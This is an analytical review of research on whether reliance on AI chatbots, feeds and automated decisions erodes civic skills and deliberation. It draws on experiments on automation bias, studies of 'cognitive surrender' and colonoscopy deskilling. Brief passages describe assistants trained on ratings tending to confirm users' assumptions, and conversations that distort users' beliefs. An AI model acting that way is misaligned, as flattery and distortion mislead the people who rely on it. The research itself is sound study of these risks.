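# Human Deskilling and Passivity under Algorithmic Optimisation: How Automated Systems Affect Civic Skills and Collective Deliberation

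## What does it mean to say that automation deskills citizens or makes them passive?

Automation deskills people when a machine takes over a task and they lose the ability to do it themselves. This is an old worry about pilots and factory workers, which scholars of AI and democracy now extend to citizens. They suggest that people who let software choose what they read, decide their benefit claims or talk them through an election may get worse at judging public matters and less inclined to act on them with others. This claim covers several different losses, which the example of an ordinary ballot can distinguish.

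*‘Who should I vote for?’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, used AI to choose among candidates in dozens of local contests in the 2026 primary. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whom to vote for. Claude recommended no one at first, because Anthropic trains it to avoid answers that could expose a political bias. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. She received voter guides, a description of each race and a suggestion to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

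She may have given up some of the skill of sorting candidates from raw material. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter in the same article, used to read the printed local paper to work out which candidates matched his libertarian values. This May he asked ChatGPT, and felt "a bit lazy". The habit of checking is separate from that skill. Rikki Powers of Baltimore opened some of the links behind Claude's summary before he voted, and still cut his research from about 20 hours to one. A voter who opens none of them may be as able as Powers but no longer look. Voters may also lose contact with other people. Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours on his porch going over his ballot with ChatGPT and not with a friend or relative, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) notes.

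The will to take part is the hardest of the four to classify, since a chatbot may well strengthen it. Robert Siebelink, a Californian overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor, used Claude to fill in his ballot in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said that such use has to be compared with the alternative, since few voters would otherwise spend hours in the county clerk's office. Every claim of loss needs the same comparison. Siebelink's satisfaction doesn't show that he learned more, however. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that voters can leave such a conversation "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Few voters use chatbots this way so far, at least in Britain, where nearly 5 percent had used one to decide their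 vote before the local elections of May 2026, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026).

### Three kinds of system, and what each one optimises

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman sorts the AI tools that replace human activity into automated decision-making, recommender systems and content generation. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) argues that all three risk deskilling people, less because individuals are lazy than because they live in "capacity-hostile environments", where AI hinders people from developing their abilities. The three kinds of tool work quite differently, and "optimised" has a different meaning for each.

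An engagement-optimised feed ranks posts by how likely the platform predicts the user is to click, watch or answer them. The software usually multiplies the predicted likelihood of each reaction by a weight the company has chosen, and orders posts by the sum. The company then tunes the software to bring in more of these reactions. The ranking does not account for whether the user understood a budget proposal or went to a meeting about it unless the company includes that in the calculation. Experiments usually compare these feeds with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

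An automated decision system makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as a benefit, a debt or a risk score. An institution sets the system's target, such as matching past outcomes or handling more cases per hour, though some systems do no statistical optimisation and only apply rules that officials wrote. Yao (2026) stresses in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that the target is chosen before the software runs, when institutions translate their purposes into eligibility rules and performance indicators. The system then works within those rules and indicators. The officials who work with the recommendation might lose something, and so might the people who receive the decision, who never chose the tool.

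AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and write text on request. Their developers train them partly on people's ratings of sample answers, which makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Giovanola (2026) warns in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimises for perceived helpfulness rather than correction, so the assistant tends to confirm what the user already assumes. Adam Johnson had noticed this tendency and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

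Of these three people, only the one using the assistant hands over a task on purpose. The person using the feed mostly does not think of choosing what to read as a task, and the benefit claimant receives a decision by letter. A finding about reliance on one kind of system therefore needs further evidence before it can be applied to the others.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from research on cockpits, clinics and classrooms. The ballot examples here are invented.

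| Term | Meaning | With a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Using an outside tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself | A voter asks for a summary of each candidate and skips their websites |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong | The voter has read a candidate's own statement on rents and goes by the chatbot's contrary version |
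| Automation complacency | Monitoring a machine too little because it is usually right | After three elections without a visible mistake, the voter stops opening the links |
| Deskilling | Losing a skill one had, because a machine now does the task | A lifelong newspaper reader can no longer sort the candidates unaided |
| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill, because a machine did the task from the start | A first-time voter begins with a chatbot and never learns how |

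Automation bias and complacency overlap, and some researchers treat them as two aspects of the same misuse of machines. Both can occur in people whose skills are intact. Deskilling is a risk for experienced people, while never-skilling is a risk for beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on medical software, traces that pair of terms to Berzin and Topol, who add a third danger, mis-skilling, in which a person learns the machine's errors as if they were sound practice. In the study of work, "deskilling" has an older sense, in which employers redesign jobs around machinery so that less trained and cheaper staff can do them. In what follows, the term describes people rather than jobs.

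Offloading is not harmful in itself. People have offloaded arithmetic to calculators and wayfinding to satellite navigation, and Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, point out that the effects depend heavily on how much of the work people offload. In their example, a student with a maths problem can have the AI submit the answer, read through the AI's solution, or ask only for a hint on how to begin. Having the AI submit the answer is substitution, in which the tool does the task for the person, while asking for a hint is scaffolding, in which the tool supports the person who does it.

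Deskilling reduces what people are able to do, while passivity reduces how much they try. Each may contribute to the other, but a capable person can give up and an incapable one can be very active. In an abstract on the PhilTech Talks site, Ferdman singles out AI environments that undermine "the capacity to will", which she regards as a meta-capacity because people need it to cultivate any other capacity.

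### What citizens stand to lose

Civic capacities are the knowledge, skills, confidence and habits that people need to judge public matters and act on them with others. Authors list different capacities depending on what they fear. *Agora* (2026), a paper about a tool for practising consensus-finding, uses a list from civic education: communication, collective decision-making and critical thinking. People learn these by doing, and a teacher could in principle test them. They allow people to take part in democratic processes rather than only observe them.

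Yao's list is the answer to a harder question, namely what people would still need if AI executed every task flawlessly. It has five entries:

- setting ends, which includes noticing when a metric has replaced a purpose;
- giving reasons that others can inspect;
- contesting a decision, with some prospect of a remedy;
- refusing a system and revising the practice around it;
- taking part in the shared activities in which people learn the other four.

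Giovanola distinguishes four kinds of agency. Epistemic agency is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and resist manipulation, and social agency is the capacity to meet others as equals, build trust and act together. Political agency is the capacity to influence collective decisions and hold power to account. Civic agency, in her narrower use of the word, covers speaking, dissenting, organising and seeking justice. Her list is the widest, and part of it falls outside the subject, because people can suffer grave losses of agency without being deskilled. Surveillance can frighten a skilled organiser into silence, for example, and a few companies can gain power over public life while every citizen reasons as well as before.

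### The chain

Put together, the argument that reliance on automated systems damages democracy has five links.

1. People rely on a system for something they would otherwise have done themselves or with others.
2. They therefore practise it less.
3. Their individual skill weakens, or never forms.
4. They bring less to public matters: they judge worse, ask for fewer reasons and trust themselves less.
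5. Groups deliberate worse, and people act together less often.

Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, listen and may change their minds before deciding something together. Collective action means acting together, as in a protest, campaign or strike, for a shared political or workplace aim.

Giovanola describes most of this chain, but is more confident about its beginning than its end. She states without qualification that people who rely too much on AI language models put less effort into questioning the framing they are given. She says only that, over time, citizens may lose confidence in their own judgement and shared civic competence may shrink. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds a reason to care about this last step even when the output is good. A system that produces a consensus without human deliberation may deliver the agreement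 without the civic learning that makes it valuable and helps make it binding. Yao describes a process that can reinforce itself, because each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to govern delegation, while the institution rebuilds its routines on the assumption that human judgement will seldom be needed. Yao presents this as conceptual analysis, not as a measurement of learning loss, and Giovanola's work is a policy paper.

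The chain can break at any step. A voter who uses a chatbot to support their own reasoning may practise more than before. Some skills fade without harming civic life: few people can still use logarithm tables, and Yao grants that a person may stop doing a routine calculation and lose no meaningful agency. A group may also manage well with a few skilled members, as democracies do when citizens leave lawmaking to representatives and monitor them through journalism, courts and opposition. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 41 percent chance.

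Automation can also reduce collective action without reducing anyone's skills. People may spend an evening on a feed instead of at a tenants' meeting, and a baffling decision letter can make a competent person give up. Giovanola mentions that if people deal with politics through individually optimised tools, participation may become more efficient but less social, and the community ties that organising depends on may weaken. So automation could harm collective action even if it does not deskill anyone, and a drop in participation would not confirm that anybody had lost a skill.

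### What counts as evidence

Much of the evidence that AI improves human performance comes from people who are still using it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper that calls deskilling an overlooked AI risk, cites a trial with almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants, in which those with generative AI did better across data science tasks. Finding out whether the consultants' own skills changed requires an unassisted test, in which they work without the software. AI can improve assisted performance while worsening unassisted performance. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students practised a new mathematical concept, some with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them. Those students did better than the others in practice and worse on a later test without AI. A third group had an AI tutor designed to probe their knowledge without giving away answers, and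 did no worse on that test than students who had never had AI. Surveys of worry often appear beside such results, but they do not measure skill. For example, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 77 percent of US physicians fear losing skills to AI, but this figure does not show whether their fear is justified.

Another difficulty is that a correlation between using automation and having weaker skills does not show that automation caused the weakness. If heavy chatbot users reason worse, the chatbot may have weakened their reasoning, or people who dislike reasoning may have taken to chatbots. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, but only for the comparison that was randomised. In the best-known deskilling study in medicine, endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent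 of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool. This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, although *Brainrot* reports that chance decided which examinations had AI assistance and concludes that exposure substantially reduced the doctors' ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only nineteen endoscopists, and other outcomes, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly. The finding is a warning sign, but it falls well short of proving that the tool reduced the doctors' skill.

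The length of use also matters. In an experiment that Carnegie Mellon University describes, people solved fewer problems after losing an assistant they had used for only about ten minutes. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do maths, so the drop more likely reflects effort, persistence or a broken rhythm than decay of a skill. Some studies cover longer periods but are less well controlled. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports on a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues about maths placement tests. Under supervision, students answered about 80 percent of word problems correctly before ChatGPT and about 60 percent afterwards, while their unsupervised answers improved. Performance on graphing problems did not decline, which is evidence against a general post-pandemic slump as the explanation. Cash and colleagues list only open questions about the effects of offloading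 over years or decades, or on people who start in early childhood.

Finally, hardly any of these tasks are civic. Cash and colleagues separate skills, which people learn for a particular kind of task, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Training seldom improves the basic abilities much, and the researchers suspect that offloading may not erode them much either. A student who forgets algebra does not thereby become a worse judge of candidates, so we cannot infer civic losses from classroom losses alone. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps practising algebra but leaves all political reading to automated systems would get worse at political reading. In the laboratory task in their review that is closest to deciding how to vote, participants learned about a topic through either Google search or an AI tool, then wrote advice to a friend without any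 technology. The AI group spent less time, learned less, and gave shorter advice that raters found less helpful.

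## Do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

People tend to watch a steady, reliable system less closely when they have other things to do, an effect researchers already knew from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks. Participants missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it went up and down. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Most likely, a system that behaved the same way for a long time gave participants with other tasks little reason to check it, and those tasks took up their attention.

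When people who supervise a machine stop checking it because it is usually right, this is called automation complacency. Automation bias affects people who take a machine's advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it. For example, a voter might back a candidate because a chatbot wrongly says the candidate opposed a rent increase. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. This happens if the chatbot's summary leaves out a candidate's fraud conviction and the voter never learns of it.

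Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. A complacent supervisor attends to something else, while a biased decision-maker may have the contrary evidence at hand but give it too little weight. The two researchers found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

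Attention is only part of the explanation. Romeo and Conti point out that people also follow machines to save effort, and they cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera in which automation bias appeared even among people with a single task. In those cases, the bias depended on how hard it was to verify the machine's output. Spotting a failure on a monitor may take a glance, but verifying a chatbot's account of a candidate's voting record could take an hour. The 1993 finding that people with nothing else to do catch the failures may therefore not apply to chatbots.

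### What people do with a chatbot's wrong answers

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint reporting three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o on each question and were free to ignore its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short justification.

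In the first experiment, people without the assistant answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. People with access to it got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

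Press reports disagree about how often people accepted wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports 80 percent. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports 73.2 percent "across 1,372 participants and over 9,500 individual trials". Both numbers are in the preprint, but neither describes all participants or all trials.

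| Share who followed the wrong advice | Out of which questions |
|---|---|
| 79.8 percent | Questions in the first experiment on which the assistant had the wrong answer and the participant opened the chat |
| 73.2 percent | The same kind of question, pooled over all three experiments, including the conditions with time limits or rewards |
| About 42 percent | All questions in the first experiment on which the assistant had the wrong answer, whether or not the participant opened the chat (52.8 percent did) |

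The last row is calculated from the preprint's figures. By a similar rough calculation, the 73.2 percent is a share of about 2,000 trials in which the assistant was wrong and people opened the chat. The other 7,500 or so trials had no assistant, a correct assistant or an unopened chat. People rejected the advice and answered correctly in 19.7 percent of the 2,000 trials, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1 percent.

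Even with the right denominator, these rates probably overstate the harm. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and more than half of the answers given without the assistant were wrong, so some of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm done by the wrong advice. The experiments also didn't record how participants reached their answers, so someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered.

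Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people still admit that they don't know something. Each participant faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that language models were likely to get wrong, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was wrong almost every time. They wanted an unreliable adviser so that the results couldn't be explained as sensible reliance on a good one, though they also mention that this model was easy to build into the survey. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

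In one of the experiments, "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 44 percent without AI to 3 percent with it. Correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent, pooled over the conditions with no money at stake, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence with no money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

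The 44 percent baseline is the highest of several. When participants also had to rate their confidence after each question, only 17 percent of responses without AI were "I don't know", perhaps because the rating encouraged them to guess. With AI, the figure was between 1 and 8 percent in every experiment, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

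The participants may have had good reason to trust the AI. Most people's experience is of assistants that are usually right, and nobody has time to verify everything. Shaw and Nave themselves grant that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal. A simple rule gives the condition under which checking pays:

**error rate × loss from an error > cost of checking**

Suppose a system is wrong 2 percent of the time, each unchecked error wastes 100 minutes, and each check takes 3 minutes. Over 100 answers, checking everything takes 300 minutes, while checking nothing wastes 200 minutes on average. Checking every answer saves time only if the error rate is above 3 percent, so a person who has stopped checking this system may have made a sound decision about their time.

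That calculation treats every answer as equally risky, which is rarely true. Suppose ten of the 100 cases are unusual and account for 1.8 of the two expected errors. Checking only those ten costs 30 and leaves an expected loss of 20 from the rest, for a total of 50. This is far better than checking everything or nothing, but it only works if the person can tell which cases are unusual. A voter who knows little about local politics might not realise that a chatbot is most likely to make mistakes about the water board contest.

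The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks catch only half the errors, the break-even error rate doubles to 6 percent, which strengthens the case for trusting the system without checking. A voter gains nothing by checking one chatbot against another that relies on the same mistaken source.

People also don't usually know the error rate. They estimate it from the errors they catch, so someone who has stopped checking may not notice if an update raises the rate from 2 to 6 percent, which is high enough to make checking every answer worthwhile. Spot-checking one answer in twenty would eventually reveal the change, at an average cost of 0.15 per answer.

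The rule doesn't account for the possibility that the person who does the checking is not the one harmed by errors. If a caseworker has to do the checking but a benefit claimant suffers the loss, the caseworker is personally better off not checking at almost any error rate. A later section covers how officials handle this. The rule also leaves out any value that checking has as practice, which matters if people lose the ability to do the task unassisted.

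The experiments partly fit this framework. When the film quiz had no stakes, participants lost nothing by typing in the AI's suggestion, even if it was wrong. In later experiments they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. In the one of these that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 73.5 on average. If that number is read as a probability, it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was mainly overconfidence. They were right 17 percent of the time and declined to answer only 2 percent of the time, losing an average of about 38 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost about 8 cents.

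Both teams tested assistants that were wrong far more often than 2 percent of the time, so neither shows directly what happens with a system that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say this is untested for "I don't know" answers. If anything, people have more reason to accept the answers of a system they have learned to trust, and its errors would be rarer and harder to spot.

### Money, feedback and time pressure

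Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In the film quiz, participants with optional access asked the AI less often when money was at stake, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In each of the three experiments that tested this, payment raised their share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the share stayed at or below 17 percent, compared with 27 to 33 percent for paid participants without AI. Payment raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 2 percent to 8 percent when every question came with a reminder of the stakes, but had no clear effect when participants read about the stakes only once. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on these responses, but the data didn't support this. They conclude that AI changed people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity for it,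 which would make the effect passivity rather than deskilling.

Participants in those comparisons chose whether to seek advice, but search engines now show AI summaries that users didn't request. In the last film experiment, the advice appeared automatically. "I don't know" responses fell from 35 to 1 percent without payment and from 39 to 7 percent with payment, similar to the earlier results.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Those who opened the chat rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, against 20 percent in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Still, they answered only 45.5 percent of questions correctly when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent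 when they had no assistant. That gap of about 19 points was larger than the control group's, which was about 12. Because participants received both money and feedback, we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

The effect of time pressure was less clear. A 30-second limit cut accuracy on questions without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, but people who opened the chat in that experiment followed wrong advice about as often with the limit as without it (72 and 75 percent). When the researchers pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject wrong advice and find the right answer, and more likely to reject it and still be wrong. Pooling the data also suggested that time pressure increased surrender, though this result was barely statistically significant.

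People also differed a good deal in how likely they were to follow the AI's mistakes. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to, and those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence, or who enjoy effortful thinking, were less likely to. These correlations do not show that teaching people to distrust AI would improve their answers. Shaw, interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, described the issue as one of calibration, meaning that people should know when to rely on the assistant.

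Feedback may matter more than the rest, because people learn a system's error rate from it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. An earlier analysis of those studies had found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies gave participants the correct answer after each case, and none randomly varied this feedback. People working with AI tended to do better in the studies with feedback, but the evidence for this was weak.

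The pattern was clearer where the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback they did somewhat better, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. This agrees with Romeo and Conti's conclusion that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and sometimes add to misplaced trust. Feedback may not be the cause, since the studies being compared differed in many ways. A later section discusses a separate remedy, designs that force people to think before they see the AI's answer.

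Errors are especially hard to notice in civic uses. A programmer finds out quickly when a suggested line of code doesn't run, but a voter who relied on a wrong summary of a candidate's position may never find out. Even a disappointing term in office wouldn't show that the summary was wrong.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Laboratory participants answer puzzles for small payments, so they may treat AI advice differently from people who seek it for their own reasons. In the largest study of such people so far, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

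Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were substantially more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for distorted beliefs as 1 in 1,300 and for distorted actions as 1 in 6,000. Software development and similar technical work made up about 40 percent of use and carried minimal risk. The researchers saw signs of actual harm less often than the potential for it. Even at these rates, they estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

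These figures are not evidence that people check what they read. Someone who copies a wrong claim from a chatbot and closes the window shows no sign of severe disempowerment, but has made the ordinary lapse that the laboratory experiments measured. Transcripts also don't show whether users checked another source afterwards. The rates are per conversation, so the share of users who ever have such a conversation will be higher. The data come from a single company's product, and that company did part of the analysis.

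The users themselves may not be a reliable source of warning. The Decoder reports that those affected at first rated the disempowering conversations positively.

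## Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

The classic argument that they do comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the people who run industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to watch the machine, which is tiring and which people do badly when failures are rare, and has to take over when the machine can't cope. Operators used to keep up the skill to take over by running the plant every day. Once the machine runs it, they get out of practice at a task they are still employed to do, and they tend to be needed when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the training operators need.

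She also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so their employers were still benefiting from skills built up before automation. Later operators would have no chance to acquire those skills. Automation therefore creates a risk of deskilling for experienced operators and of never-skilling for their successors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Supervisors have to judge whether each step is safe, and the paper argues that long use of such systems wears down the knowledge they need to do so. In its words, "oversight degrades the overseer". However, it is a position paper and relies partly on software developers' reports about their own attention. Neither it nor Bainbridge's paper measures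 how much skill people lose, or how quickly.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Carnegie Mellon's account of people who did worse after ten minutes with an assistant comes from this work. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to work with an AI assistant or alone during a practice phase.

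The original version used twelve fraction problems, ranging from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three steps. The AI group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The panel then disappeared without warning, and both groups tried the same three problems unaided. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and could skip problems without penalty. Each session took 13 to 15 minutes.

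| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved, AI group and control group | Test problems skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original version | 305 of 354 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, revised version | 585 of 667 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 of 201 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original version is not reliable. To leave out anyone who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This rule removed weak participants from the control group, but those in the AI group could stay in by copying three answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. If everyone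 they dropped would have solved none of the test problems, putting those people back gives about 54 percent for the control group and 55 percent for the AI group, and the gap disappears. That assumption is extreme, but it isn't far-fetched for people who solved at most two practice problems.

Liu and colleagues saw this problem and designed the revised version to address it. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers dropped those who got none right. This and the attention check removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7 percent with AI and 12.9 percent without. The control group also had a panel of worked examples that was later removed, so both groups lost some help just before the test. The gap shrank to 6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

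The AI group also skipped slightly more problems in the revised version, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The evidence that AI makes people give up, the first claim in the paper's title, is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems. The difference in skipping is statistically significant only in the original fractions experiment, which had unbalanced groups, and in the reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

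Of the three experiments, the reading one comes closest to testing a civic skill. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. Two of the three test questions were about local policy (protected bus lanes and abolishing library late fees). After five practice questions, people who had practised with AI scored 13 points lower on the test than those who had practised alone.

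Within the AI group of the revised fractions experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61 percent who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the test problems, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This difference does not establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe, because participants were randomly assigned access to the assistant but chose how to use it. People who cared less about the task may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up afterwards. The groups did about equally well on the three easy fractions at the start, but performance on easy fractions is a weak indicator of how hard someone will try on difficult ones.

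The best sign of self-selection is that the 12 percent who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the test problems, while the control group, who had also worked without AI, solved 77 percent. Having an assistant without using it doesn't teach fractions, so these people were probably keener or more able from the start. Those who asked for hints could have differed in the same way from those who asked for answers.

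The drop has several possible explanations that don't involve deskilling. Liu and colleagues suggest that watching a machine finish a task in seconds makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments tested neither idea. A simpler possibility is that the AI group missed a warm-up. The control group had just done eleven or twelve problems by hand, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while much of the AI group had been copying.

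### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of actual deskilling is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors working unaided went from finding adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients to 22.4 percent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

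In late 2021 the clinics installed detection software that turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers counted only examinations done without it, comparing 795 patients from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

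The best reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill comes from the results on days when the software was on. With AI they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier, although a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 points. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined so far that the software couldn't make up the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the software.

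A change in the patients might explain the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, but they also note that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

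The fall was also uneven in a way that fits regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start fell by 8 and 12 points, and the other two fell less. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors, and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men. Lost skill could also produce this pattern if the best doctors had the most to lose, and the study's data can't distinguish the two explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. If the clinics were busier, the doctors may have hurried.

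The best evidence against deskilling is more recent. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which the Norwegian quality registry uses in place of the adenoma rate. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before they used the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

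The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before using the software, 39.5 percent while using it, and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, the last rate was no different from the first. The software helped the doctors while they used it, but seems to have had no lasting effect on their skill.

This is reassuring but not decisive. The Norwegian study had no control group, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also did not improve their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Another optimistic commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses colonoscopy data from Okumura and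 colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

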